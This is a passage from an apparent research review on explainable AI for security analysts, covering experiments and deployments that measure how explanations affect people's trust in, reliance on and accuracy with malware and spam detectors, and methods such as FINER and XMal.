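| Share of the AI's verdicts that are right | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| 80% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
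| 90% | 89.5% | 87.0% |

The extra scepticism improves decisions with the weakest AI but worsens them with the best one. People catch more of the best AI's mistakes, but it makes few, and they also reject more of its many correct verdicts. When the AI is 80% accurate, the gains and losses cancel out. An experiment with such an AI could therefore find lower trust and unchanged performance, as Roch and colleagues did, even though the explanations had changed many decisions.

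We can't judge whether the participants' lower trust was unjustified without knowing the AI's accuracy and how often people followed its mistakes, and the paper's abstract gives neither number. We also need to consider how harmful each kind of mistake is. Blocking a harmless domain and leaving a malicious one open lower accuracy equally, but a security team may prefer to block ten harmless domains rather than miss one that controls malware.

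Self-reported trust is a poor substitute for these numbers. The analysts whom Rastogi and colleagues interviewed said they would tolerate some errors, but their answers do not show whether people follow wrong advice more often when it comes with an explanation. An earlier experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, measured this.

### Following a spam classifier's mistakes

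Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Sage Advice?*, recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant sorted 80 emails, half of them spam. For each email, they saw a model's verdict, the sender's name, the subject line, and whether the email contained a link, an attachment or a photo, but not its text. For four fifths of the emails, they also saw three or seven features with their SHAP importance, in a table or a graph.

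The model was right on half the emails for one group of participants and on 70 of the 80, or about 88%, for the other. The researchers set these rates. They trained a random forest on 13 yes-or-no features, such as spelling errors or an urgent tone, and picked only emails that it classified correctly. They then created mistakes by reversing the verdict and leaving the features and their weights unchanged.

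Showing features made no significant difference to overall accuracy, whatever their number or format. The project's full report, by Smith, Acquesta and colleagues (2021), *SAGE Intrusion Detection System*, gives enough figures to estimate how often people followed right and wrong verdicts. Overall accuracy and overall agreement with the model together determine a and b in the formula above, so the last two rows of this table are estimates:

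| | Model right on 50% | Model right on 88% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants' accuracy | 57% | 73% |
| Agreement with the model, all verdicts | 74% | 76% |
| Agreement with right verdicts | 81% | 78% |
| Agreement with wrong verdicts | 67% | 58% |

When the model was no better than a coin toss, people followed it about three quarters of the time, including on two thirds of its mistakes. With the better model, they scored 73%, when always agreeing with it would have scored 88%. They scored lower because they rejected many of its correct verdicts and followed more than half of the wrong ones. Telling people to trust a model more, or to trust it less, would not fix both problems.

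Trust scores didn't reflect the model's quality. On a scale from 8 to 40, people gave the coin-toss model an average of 29.4 and the better model 29.2. People with high trust were not significantly more likely to agree with the model than people with low trust. Stites and colleagues say in their abstract that trust had the largest impact on the decision process, but this impact was on speed, with low-trust participants taking longer to answer. Participants received no feedback on their answers, which probably explains why they couldn't tell a good model from a bad one. If trust ratings can be this uninformative, the lower ratings that Roch and colleagues found don't establish that people relied on the AI less.

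The response times suggest that many participants hardly read the explanations. Correct answers took about 3.8 seconds on average when participants saw only a verdict and about 4.2 seconds when they saw a table of seven features. The extra 0.4 seconds is enough to read only one or two words. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when people in a hurry see an explanation than of what they could learn by studying one.

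### More explanation and more missed spam

Explanations did affect how well people caught one kind of mistake. When the model that was usually right called a spam email "not spam", people were best at catching the error if they saw no features, and significantly worse with three of the four displays that showed features. In security, missing this kind of error is the more harmful mistake, since it corresponds to an analyst closing an alert about a real attack.

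The finding needs to be replicated because each participant in this group saw only one such email per display, and the effect emerged from follow-up comparisons among many combinations of display, verdict and model accuracy. The report is also inconsistent about which display was the exception. It is the three-feature table in the text but the three-feature graph in a caption. Smith and colleagues warn in their summary that explanations may persuade people to accept both false positives and false negatives, but this experiment supports the warning only for false negatives with the more accurate model.

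The researchers created mistakes by reversing only the verdict, so a spam email labelled "not spam" still came with the features that had marked it as spam. In one respect, this gave explanations an unusually good chance to help, because a careful reader could have noticed that the evidence contradicted the verdict. People still agreed with the wrong verdict more often. Genuine mistakes would probably be harder to catch, because when a model misclassifies an email, some features usually support the wrong verdict.

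The features were also informative. The sender's name matched the address in every harmless email but in only 20% of the spam. If participants had checked this for every email and called each mismatch spam, they would have been right 90% of the time, more often than the better model. The display didn't always include this feature, but it always showed whether an email contained a link, and calling every email with a link spam would have been right 80% of the time. Participants with the coin-toss model were right only 57% of the time, so they evidently didn't know which features to look for, and they didn't learn this from the explanations.

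Stites and colleagues caution that their participants were likely novices in both machine learning and security, and that experts might behave differently. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people skilled at a task relied less on automation for it. That fits the participants in the domain-blocking experiment, who had their own criteria. Lay people who don't know what spam looks like have little basis for questioning the model's classification.

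*Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on a deployment at Sandia, summarises the experiment as evidence of high inherent trust in the model. "High agreement" would be more accurate, because the trust scores didn't predict agreement.

### Four styles of explanation in a security dashboard

More favourable results come from Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, an experiment with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students who had a background in IT security. Each participant triaged 16 simulated alerts in a dashboard, deciding whether each was a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive. Two senior analysts had settled the right answers beforehand. An AI made a recommendation for every alert, and participants saw four alerts with each of these explanations:

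- a confidence display, with bars and colours showing how likely the AI considered its verdict to be right,
- a written rationale of two or three sentences, which a language model produced from a fixed template,
- a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats,
- a hybrid, which showed a confidence bar first and a rationale on request.

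Some counterfactuals came with sliders, so that participants could change a value and watch the recommendation shift.

| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
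| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

People made more correct decisions with counterfactuals than with confidence displays or rationales, though counterfactuals took the most effort. One participant called them "the clearest way to test whether the AI's logic matched my mental model". A list of features shows whether the AI considered the same evidence as the analyst. A slider might help with this coherence check because it also shows how the AI responds when the evidence changes.

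The accuracy figures are less reliable than they look because each percentage rests on only 96 decisions, with 24 people judging four alerts per style. The gap between 65% and 82% is therefore about 16 decisions. Rajhans reports F = 18.42 for the differences in accuracy, where F compares the variation between styles with the variation that remains within people. But someone who judges four alerts can score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so individual scores are very noisy. If right and wrong answers varied as they ordinarily do, these averages would give an F of about 3, which is barely significant. A value of 18 would require nearly all participants to show the same pattern across the four styles. The ranking of the styles may still be right, but the reported F makes it look far more certain than 96 decisions per style would normally allow. Rajhans also advises caution because of the small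 sample.

The hybrid's success is also odd, because its two parts, a confidence bar and a rationale, led to 65% and 71% correct decisions on their own. Perhaps people read the rationale more carefully when they had chosen to open it. Rajhans observed that participants read rationales quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically, which increased over-reliance among novices.

### Setting the two results side by side

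Rajhans's results don't contradict those of Roch and colleagues, because Rajhans compared four styles of explanation only with one another, not with a recommendation alone. The hybrid could be better than a confidence bar without being better than a recommendation with no explanation. If analysts given only a recommendation had been right 82% of the time, the same data would mean that the hybrid made no difference and the other three styles made analysts less accurate.

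Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right, so a higher score could mean that the explanations persuaded people rather than improved their judgement. If the AI was right on 90% of alerts, an explanation that made people agree with it more often would raise their accuracy, even if they learned nothing about the alert. The same explanation would lower their accuracy with a poor AI. The changed decisions don't show whether judgement improved either, because although Rajhans calls the hybrid's 23% "justified" reversals, the definition counts any change of mind after reading the explanation, including a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

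The trust results point in opposite directions, but this conflict too is smaller than it seems. Rajhans calls the scores "trust calibration", meaning that trust matches what a system deserves, but they come from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the AI. A score of 77.9 shows more trust than 54.2, but it shows better calibration only if the AI deserved that trust. One of Rajhans's own guidelines is that designers should aim for appropriate rather than maximum trust.

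If seeing a decision boundary creates ambiguity, counterfactuals should lower trust, since they show what would flip a verdict. But in Rajhans's experiment, counterfactuals produced more trust than confidence displays did. Perhaps the boundaries there made sense to the participants. It is much easier to accept that an alert would matter less if its source were not a known threat than that a domain becomes safe on its thirtieth day. A follow-up experiment could test this by showing people boundaries that make sense and boundaries that don't, with equally accurate verdicts.

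### Other recent experiments

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that helps users investigate intrusion alerts but does not recommend a verdict. The assistant picks the kinds of evidence that seem most relevant to an alert, such as packet counts or the contents of the traffic, and uses SHAP to show what counts for and against each type of attack. Thirteen people who did not work as analysts classified alerts with and without it. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 21.1% and they needed 24% less time.

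These gains are large, but they come from the whole assistant, which chose the evidence, displayed statistics about it and explained it. Any of these steps could have helped. Comparing the full assistant with a version that picks the same evidence but omits the SHAP values would isolate the effect of the explanation. The design is still interesting in light of the domain-blocking experiment because it leaves people free to apply their own criteria. They could still get bad advice, since the displayed evidence can favour the wrong type of attack. Researchers could measure this by counting how often people choose the type with the strongest displayed evidence when that type is wrong.

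In *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025), 750 participants saw phishing warnings with explanations written by people or by one of two language models. Some explanations listed suspicious features and others were counterfactual. Well-constructed explanations by language models reduced susceptibility to phishing at least as much as the human-written ones. This outcome measures behaviour, which is an advantage over trust ratings. But clicks on phishing links would also fall if people obeyed every warning, so a fair test of judgement has to include some false warnings. The study concerns people who receive phishing emails, not professionals who investigate them.

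In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses*, which is closer to analysts' work, researchers observed participants using an AI triage tool in simulated scenarios. The wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could lead people to over-rely on the tool or become lastingly sceptical of it. If wording alone can do this, experiments that compare explanation methods need to keep the wording constant.

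### Coherence as an experimental variable

These experiments varied whether people saw an explanation, its style, its author or the number of features in it. None varied how well the explanations agreed with expert knowledge, so they can't show whether the incoherent attributions that troubled the experts in the PDF and log reviews lead to worse decisions.

The Sandia experiment came closest, by accident, to testing how decisions are affected by whether the evidence fits the model's verdict. The researchers reversed verdicts without changing the features, so the evidence fitted the verdict when the model was right and clashed with it when the model was wrong. The effect of this fit therefore can't be separated from the effect of the model's correctness. The participants also lacked the expert knowledge with which an explanation might agree.

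A direct test could use two equally accurate detectors that make the same mistakes on the same files. Researchers would train one on evidence that analysts recognise, such as keylogging calls and network contacts, and the other on equally predictive features that mean little to them. Analysts would first write down their own criteria, then judge files with one of the detectors, with or without a faithful attribution. The researchers could then measure how coherence changes a and b, the rates at which people follow right and wrong verdicts.

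Coherent explanations may well raise both rates. They would then help with an accurate detector and do harm with a poor one, the reverse of the scepticism in the earlier example. An incoherent explanation might protect analysts from a detector's mistakes by making them look at the file themselves. Showing a third group coherent but unfaithful explanations, like the rules Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote for their bail classifier, could reveal how much of the benefit comes from the explanations being true.

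Such an experiment would need many analysts. If each analyst judged ten files that the detector got wrong, and all were equally inclined to follow the detector, detecting a fall in b from 50% to 40% would take about 40 analysts per group. Because analysts differ a lot in how readily they follow the detector, a realistic number is closer to 100 per group. Singh and colleagues trained their assistant on simulated analysts partly because real ones are hard to recruit.

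## Use of explanations in live and simulated operations

Researchers can show an explanation to every participant in an experiment, but analysts at work decide for themselves what to open. After their spam experiment, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories therefore added an explanation display to the tools of a working security team and logged what the analysts did with it. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes the deployment as a failure for this team because the analysts hardly used the display.

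### The Sandia deployment

Eleven analysts took turns handling incidents, with a different person in charge each week. They reviewed each alert and promoted those that needed further work to "events", which several team members could then investigate. They worked mainly in an incident tracking system, which showed the alert with a detector's verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. A second program, the object scanning system, held details of the suspicious file.

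The researchers put the explanations in the second program, behind a collapsed menu. An analyst who opened the menu saw the ten features that most influenced the verdict for a PDF or a macro (a small program inside an office document). Red bars pointed right for features that counted towards "malicious", and green bars pointed left for features that counted towards "benign".

The numbers came from TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of decision trees to calculate SHAP values. It works only for tree-based models, so this deployment provides no direct evidence about explanations of deep networks. But a SHAP chart for a deep network would look much the same, and the analysts would still have had to leave their main screen to see it. TreeSHAP doesn't depend on random sampling, so changes in the rankings between runs are unlikely to be why analysts didn't use the explanations.

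To avoid interrupting the analysts, the researchers added code that recorded clicks and mouse movements. They took the rest of the data from existing records of who had viewed an alert and whether anyone had promoted it. They collected data for 36 days before the new display was introduced and 43 days after. The analysts already had an older explanation display in the first period, so the study compares two displays rather than work with and without explanations.

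The detector raised 2,834 alerts in these 79 days, and the analysts promoted 17 of them:

| | Before the new display | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts promoted to events | 9 | 8 |
| Events for which analysts opened the explanation | 2 | 2 |
| Average time those events stayed open | 85 minutes | 724 minutes |

The times can't be compared, because one of the two later events stayed open for almost a day. The opening rates, 22% and 25%, are also very imprecise. The 25% is two out of eight, which is compatible with a true rate from 3% to 65%.

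Nyre-Yu and colleagues analysed only the promoted alerts and don't report how often analysts opened explanations for the other 2,817. Those alerts made up nearly all of the triage, and explanations could help analysts dismiss the false alarms among them quickly. Analysts may have used the display even less for alerts they dismissed in seconds than for promoted ones.

### Did the explanations affect accuracy?

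In their abstract, Nyre-Yu and colleagues say that the explanation tools did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) and *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) both cite this result, but there is very little evidence for it. The researchers compared analysts' conclusions with the detector's verdicts, which measures agreement, not accuracy. The new display was open in two events, and in one of them the detector's verdict was "uncertain", so agreement could be measured in only one event. The deployment shows that analysts seldom opened explanations for promoted alerts, but it can't show whether opening them would have helped.

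There is even less evidence about trust. The researchers invited all 11 analysts to fill in a 16-item questionnaire and sent reminders, but only one replied, which is too few to show that the tools increased trust. Nyre-Yu and colleagues had written in the abstract of a 2021 paper on the deployment that the tools did increase trust, but by 2022 they had changed this to say that the tools were "intended to increase trust".

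### Why the analysts left the explanations closed

Nyre-Yu and colleagues give four reasons for the disuse.

The evidence analysts needed was elsewhere, mostly in the incident tracking system, which included summaries that developers had built from analysts' feedback. Analysts could also look at the file itself. The records of the 17 events are consistent with this. The detector had classified 11 of the files as benign, and the analysts agreed about ten of them, but someone had still thought the alerts worth promoting, so something other than the detector's verdict must have prompted the extra work. The researchers mention that several detection tools often disagreed about the files that reached analysts. A list of reasons why one tool classified a file as benign wouldn't explain why another had flagged it.

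In addition, analysts doing triage had to decide about the file, not check the detector, and working out why one of many detection tools had flagged it was a slow way to decide. The researchers had assumed that understanding a model's decisions would help with triage, and they now call this "a false premise". They add that taking the same manual steps for every file, whichever tool flagged it, may keep decisions consistent.

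The display's location further reduced its use. Analysts had to leave their main screen to see it, and for one event they never opened the scanning system. Morris (2022) is more cautious in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, a slide presentation with the same title as the paper, and says only that the location "may have reduced" use. The researchers held a day of training, but not everyone could attend, and some analysts said they didn't use the display because they had missed it.

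The fourth reason, that analysts already trusted the detector, is the least certain. The researchers inferred it from behaviour. Analysts agreed with 15 of the detector's 16 definite verdicts, but they could have reached the same conclusions independently. Nyre-Yu and colleagues also report that analysts validated the detector's output with their existing tools, which they would have had little reason to do if they simply trusted it. They may have trusted their own routine for checking files more than any single tool in it.

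A follow-up study could separate these causes by moving the collapsed menu to the main screen for a random half of the alerts. If analysts then opened it often, its location would have been the main obstacle. If they still ignored it, the more likely cause would be that it didn't help with their task. If they opened it for a few weeks and then stopped, they had probably read the explanations and found them unhelpful, and researchers could ask them why.

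The deployment isn't evidence that explanations fail because they disagree with expert knowledge. Poor coherence isn't among the four reasons, and nobody asked the analysts whether the highlighted features made sense. Analysts who hadn't opened the list couldn't have rejected its content. They might have remembered confusing features from the old display, but the study has no data on this. A perfectly coherent list in the same menu might have had just as few readers.

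### What the model maintainers wanted

The analysts weren't interested in checking the detector, so the researchers looked for people who were and interviewed three of its maintainers for an hour each. One had helped create the models, another was a former analyst who tried to make the output more usable, and the third built, tested and retrained the detector every week or month.

They start by finding wrong verdicts and borderline cases. They then decide whether each file is malicious, sometimes by repeating the analysts' investigation, and whether to add the file to the training data. All three wanted explanations with more information than the display offered, including the detector's confidence in its verdict.

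They also asked for the totals of all features counting towards "malicious" and "benign", and for control over which features they saw. Without the totals, a display that shows only some of the features can mislead. Suppose a detector uses 300 features, its base value is zero, and a score above zero means "malicious". The ten features on the display add 1.5 to the score, and each of the other 290 subtracts 0.005, or 1.45 altogether. The final score is 0.05, so the detector is nearly undecided, but the display makes the file look clearly malicious even though every bar is correct. Showing the two totals would make clear how close the verdict was.

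Some feature names were also hard to interpret. The researchers point out that `pdf text keyword view` could mean several things to someone who didn't build the detector. A related request was to see what had triggered a feature, such as the relevant part of the PDF, because the display listed only names and scores. Both changes would help analysts too, since they had to open the file in another tool to find the evidence.

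The maintainers were more interested in explanations than the analysts were. This evidence comes from only three interviews, and the researchers warn against generalising. Nobody logged whether the maintainers used the display or whether it helped them fix an error. The main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the detector's, but the analysts nearly always agreed with the detector. If the analysts were following the detector, and the maintainer used their decisions as labels, the detector's mistakes could end up in its own training data. Repeating the investigation, as the maintainers sometimes did, would guard against this.

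### Reactions from people who did look at attributions

*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller project at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, that added SHAP and LIME to a web application for analysts who test software. A neural network classified Python files by whether they implemented machine learning, so that analysts could find code that might need extra testing. The application highlighted words that counted for or against each classification.

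SHAP sometimes marked words as strong evidence for the verdict when LIME marked the same words as strong evidence against it. The researchers had hoped that a second method would make the explanations more reliable, but the contradictions confused people. Some users also couldn't tell the explanation from the model. After the researchers explained the difference, users tended to expect SHAP and LIME to retrain the model and correct its mistakes automatically.

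One user tested coherence directly by asking whether the model should rely on words like `def` or `print`, which appear in all kinds of Python programs. The question was useful for a maintainer because it could point to a shortcut. The application's example files suggest another shortcut. The network gave `uses_np_no_ml.py` an 87.4% chance of implementing machine learning, although the file's name suggests that it uses NumPy, a general library for numerical work, without any machine learning. Suh and colleagues mention NumPy as a keyword the classifier had learned to use.

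The attributions helped users ask useful questions about the model, but checking highlighted words file by file was a burden. Users wanted summaries that would interrupt their work less. These are early impressions from demonstrations, and the researchers hadn't yet done a formal evaluation.

### Six Navy analysts and two detectors

A detector can confuse analysts even before anyone adds an attribution, if they don't know what its score means. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) observed six US Navy analysts on a simulated network of about 1,000 addresses, where automated "users" sent email and visited websites. The researchers attacked the network by planting malware on one machine, stealing administrator credentials, moving to another machine and copying data out. The analysts had 75 minutes with each of two detectors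 and said aloud what they were thinking.

One detector was a commercial product that extracted files from network traffic and scored them from 1 (benign) to 10 (malicious). The other, Situ, gave each network flow an anomaly score. A high score meant the traffic was unusual, not that it was malicious. Before the test, the researchers explained how Situ calculated its scores and took questions.

The analysts still used Situ's scores in very different ways. Some didn't understand the difference between anomalous and malicious, and struggled to connect scores with an attacker's actions or decide which anomalies to investigate first. One analyst chose a personal cut-off and ignored flows that carried little data. Another looked for a sequence of actions that could form an attack, but didn't know which anomalies to follow up.

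The table gives the number of attack actions each analyst found and the share of their conclusions that were false, meaning that they had taken harmless activity for an attack:

| Analyst | Experience | Situ: actions found | Situ: false conclusions | Malware detector: actions found | Malware detector: false conclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 2 months | 3 | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| A2 | 3 years | 4 | 43% | 1 | 67% |
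| A3 | 1 year | 2 | 50% | 4 | 20% |
| A4 | 1 year | 1 | 80% | 2 | 50% |
| A5 | 8 years | 2 | 71% | 4 | 0% |
| A6 | 5 years | 3 | 50% | 5 | 33% |

On average, 57% of an analyst's conclusions were false with Situ and 28% with the malware detector. The malware detector labelled files directly, while Situ left more for analysts to work out, so the higher figure doesn't make Situ the worse detector.

Only A2 claimed afterwards to understand how Situ calculated its scores. A2 also found the most attack actions with Situ and had the lowest share of false conclusions, despite doing poorly with the malware detector. This result from one person would fit the idea that understanding a score helps people use it. A5 came closest to using an attribution by checking which of Situ's internal models had contributed most to a score, but still drew false conclusions 71% of the time. Knowing what raised a score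 may not help much if the analyst can't tell whether the unusual activity is dangerous.

A faithful attribution could even make this confusion worse. Suppose an anomaly detector flags a new nightly backup because it sends far more data than usual. The attribution would rank bytes sent first. An analyst who understands the score would ask what had changed on the network, but one who reads it as a probability of malice could take the same attribution as evidence of data theft. An explanation for such a detector should therefore state what the score measures and what normal activity the traffic was compared with before listing any features.

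A different problem with the malware detector was that it reported 100% confidence for every verdict, which led one analyst to ask, "Why trust this score?" Oesch and colleagues attribute this distrust to an unclear understanding of how the tool produced the score. But the suspicion seems reasonable, because a score that never changes can't help anyone separate reliable verdicts from doubtful ones. The confidence scores that the Sandia maintainers requested would likewise be useful only if they varied and if verdicts with higher confidence were right more often.

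The same analyst wanted a clearer, more detailed explanation of why the tool classified a file as malicious. Oesch and colleagues recommend putting short explanations of each score inside the tool, with links to more detail, and testing whether analysts understand them. Such tests matter because analysts' enthusiasm did not indicate understanding. In the follow-up survey, every comment about whether analysts would use Situ at work was positive.

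### Unused models at a financial organisation

In *We Really Need the Help of AI*, a Dutch case study, Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025) interviewed six analysts, six data scientists and three leaders in the security department of a large international financial organisation. Analysts there had doubts about the detectors themselves. According to an informal poll, the department's analysts used few of the models that its data scientists had built for them.

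Many analysts didn't understand how the models worked and saw them as "magic". One analyst felt more confident checking all the data personally than relying on a model. Participants said SHAP plots could be too complex and took analysts too long to interpret. A data scientist thought that analysts who understood a model were less surprised when it suddenly produced more results, because they could work out the cause. An attribution for one alert provides little of this understanding, which is about how the model behaves in general.

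The researchers recommend simpler explanations and suggest borrowing a display from a study of fraud analysts, which shows the six most important features in green and red. Analysts rarely opened Sandia's display, which was already quite similar, with ten features in the same two colours. Simplifying it would make it quicker to read but wouldn't give analysts a reason to open it.

The two cases also suggest that analysts' trust in a detector does not reliably predict whether they will use its explanations. At Sandia, the researchers thought that analysts ignored explanations because they trusted the detector. At the financial organisation, analysts distrusted the models and did not use them, so they had no verdicts that needed explaining. Explanations may be used most by people who use a detector but doubt a particular verdict.

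Slavova and Zhauniarovich didn't log what analysts used, and most of the analysts they interviewed already had some involvement with AI projects. A data scientist suspected that analysts were "afraid of telling us that they are not using all of the models", and analysts gave more honest feedback in casual conversation than in meetings. A team that relied on meetings to find out whether its explanations were useful could easily get the wrong answer, which is a good reason to log use.

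### When explanations become part of the work

At Sandia, analysts could avoid the extra reading by leaving a menu closed. The University at Buffalo School of Management's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* (2026) describes workplaces where such reading is harder to avoid. Analysts there receive fewer alerts but have more supporting material to evaluate for each one. The article covers Singh and Mulgund's research on "explanation load" and reports 32 interviews, but the abstract of their paper reports 12. The university states that AI wrote the article and staff edited it, so the abstract is the safer source, unless the researchers added interviews later.

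The interviewees also used explanations after making a decision. Whether they thought they could defend the decision to regulators, lawyers or internal auditors affected when they followed or overrode the AI. When a person and the AI disagreed, organisations required a second opinion, approval by two people or a written justification. Logging clicks during triage could miss this later use of explanations, because someone may open one only when writing up the case.

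Coherent explanations help teams defend their decisions, largely regardless of how the detector works, because an auditor who can't test the detector will probably find a sensible-looking reason more convincing than a strange one. The interviews don't show whether this leads teams to prefer unfaithful explanations, or measure how much time explanations take.

### Tools that take over part of the analysts' work

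Analysts adopt new tools that save them work. Hahn and Mamoon spent six months with a company's security team and worked with its analysts to build several tools based on language models. One tool helped analysts write database queries, a slow part of their investigations. A month after the researchers left, two of three analysts said the team was still using the tools. Their statements are weaker evidence than a usage log, and the project didn't test attributions.

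Analysts were less keen on parts of the project that gave them more to do. The query tool needed written descriptions of how they investigated alerts. They were willing to discuss their methods but didn't make time to write them down until their director required it. Some also didn't know at first what data the tools could access, so Hahn and colleagues changed the interface and let analysts add information of their own. Analysts needed an explanation of what information the tool had, because that determined which questions they could usefully ask.

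Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help interpreting technical data and writing, and they made the decisions themselves. They evidently wanted explanations, but mainly of the data they were looking at. An attribution could fit into this routine if analysts could request it when they doubted a verdict, and if it took them straight to the evidence in the file.

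## Explanations rewritten with expert knowledge or language models

Developers have tried to give analysts more sensible explanations by retraining the detector, translating its features into descriptions of behaviour, and having a language model write a report. Each method can make an explanation more coherent. But an explanation that pleases experts can still be unfaithful, so someone has to check whether the rewritten version describes what the detector used.

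### Retraining a detector with its own explanations

*FINER* (He, Lou and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the one behind the trend tests) illustrates the problem using a detector that reads an Android app as a sequence of opcodes, the elementary instructions of a program. One flagged app had 28,245 opcodes, and those LIME highlighted were scattered through the whole sequence. A single opcode isn't malicious, so the list gave an analyst nothing to investigate. FINER changes both the detector and the units that receive attribution scores.

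To retrain the detector, FINER uses the plain gradient to find the top-ranked parts of each file that the detector flags, then creates altered copies:

1. For correctly flagged malware, it replaces the top-ranked parts with material from benign files and labels the copy benign.
2. It makes a second copy of the same malware that keeps the top-ranked parts and replaces the rest, and labels this one malicious.
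3. For harmless files that the detector wrongly flagged, it makes both kinds of copy and labels them all benign.

Training then minimises

L(original files) + λ₁ L(copies from step 1) + λ₂ L(copies from step 2) + λ₃ L(copies from step 3)

where L is the usual classification loss and the λs set the weight of each group. This pushes the detector to behave as its explanations described, so the explanations become more faithful partly because the detector has changed to fit them.

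No expert marks any evidence during this training, because labelling the malicious functions in thousands of files would take too long. The method could therefore reinforce a shortcut the detector has already learned. If the gradient ranks the signing artefact from the earlier worked example first, step 1 removes the artefact, leaves the keylogging call in place and labels the copy benign. Step 2 puts the artefact among harmless material and labels the copy malicious. Both steps teach the detector to rely more on the artefact. Only step 3 works against this, and only if the training data include harmless files that contain the artefact and are wrongly flagged by the detector.

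### Scores for whole functions

FINER uses expert knowledge to choose "intelligible components", the units that the explanation ranks. For malware, these are the program's functions, which standard reverse-engineering tools can identify. For LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, FINER replaces whole functions with benign material instead of altering single opcodes. For gradient methods, it adds up the absolute scores inside each function, so a function that counted strongly towards "benign" could rank near the top.

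FINER then combines six attribution methods separately for each file. It replaces the k components that a method ranks highest and measures how far the malicious score drops, where k is the number of components an analyst is willing to read. Each method's weight is

wᵢ = max(0, dropᵢ) / Σ max(0, dropⱼ)

If the drops for three methods were 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, their weights would be 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The final attribution is the weighted sum of the methods' rescaled scores.

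He and colleagues also used this drop to measure faithfulness. The table gives the average drop for integrated gradients and for the combination of all six methods.

| Detector | Components replaced | Integrated gradients, original detector | Integrated gradients, retrained detector | Six methods, retrained detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Android malware | 25 functions | 0.130 | 0.159 | 0.178 |
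| Windows malware | 25 functions | 0.103 | 0.187 | 0.208 |
| Vulnerable code | 10 tokens | 0.395 | 0.475 | 0.592 |

Retraining didn't reduce accuracy, and it rose from 88.8% to 90.4% on Windows malware. But some of the improvement in faithfulness follows from the design, because Step 1 trains the detector to lower its score when the top-ranked parts are removed, and the combination favours whichever method causes the largest drop. The tables also don't include a comparison with replacing random functions, even though random removal can beat a real attribution.

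The drops are small for the two malware detectors. Lowering the score by half a point required replacing about 1,000 functions in an Android app or 350 in a Windows program. The detectors may base their scores on many functions, or the remaining functions may carry the same evidence as the ones replaced. Either way, an analyst who reads the top 25 functions can't expect the verdict to depend on them alone.

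The result also depends on whether functions or individual features are masked. When He and colleagues masked the same number of individual features as the top 25 functions contained, the original Windows detector's malicious score rose slightly. After retraining, masking them barely changed the score. The evidence for faithfulness therefore applies to rankings of functions, not to the low-level features inside them.

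### What analysts contributed to FINER

Analysts had no part in the training, but experts' labels and opinions helped to test the result. Experts had marked the malicious functions in 13 files from three malware samples. On these files, FINER's rankings had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.78 for DeepReflect, a tool that looks for unusual functions, and 0.68 for integrated gradients on an earlier detector. In a file that steals passwords, the two functions FINER ranked highest were the main ones for decrypting and copying the passwords. These results measure the coherence of the explanations but not their faithfulness.

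Five experienced malware analysts all thought highlighted functions would be more useful than highlighted opcodes. After reading the code of several malware files, they chose FINER's explanations over DeepReflect's every time. They rated FINER's explanations 4 out of 5 on average, and in some cases estimated that an explanation could save more than 70% of the manual work.

Nobody timed the analysts with and without the explanations. The files were also fairly small, averaging 71 functions, compared with around 1,000 in the Windows programs in the main dataset. The analysts asked to see how data and control pass between the highlighted functions, which better attributions wouldn't show. A function that collects passwords and another that opens a connection are much more informative if the analyst knows that the first passes data to the second.

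### Translating features into behaviours

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why an Android App is Classified as Malware?*, kept the detector's features and translated them into sentences. Their system is XMal, the one that Li and Gadyatskaya singled out for comparing its explanations numerically with known facts. Its detector reads 158 yes-or-no features, of which 97 are API calls (requests that an app makes to Android) and 61 are permissions. An attention layer gives each feature a weight:

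eⱼ = Σ xₖ wₖⱼ  and  αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / Σ exp(eₖ)

Both sums run over k, xₖ is 1 if the app has feature k, and wₖⱼ is a number learned in training. The detector multiplies each feature by its weight αⱼ and passes the results to further layers, which produce the verdict. XMal explains the verdict with the six features in the app that have the largest weights.

Wu and colleagues argue that these weights avoid the approximation error of methods like LIME because they are part of the detector. The weights do avoid that error, but they may not measure how much each feature contributed to the verdict. After the later layers, a feature with a weight of 0.6 could have no effect on the verdict, or could make the app look harmless. Every weight is positive, so the weights can't show which way a feature pushed the verdict. Removing the six features would show whether they affect it.

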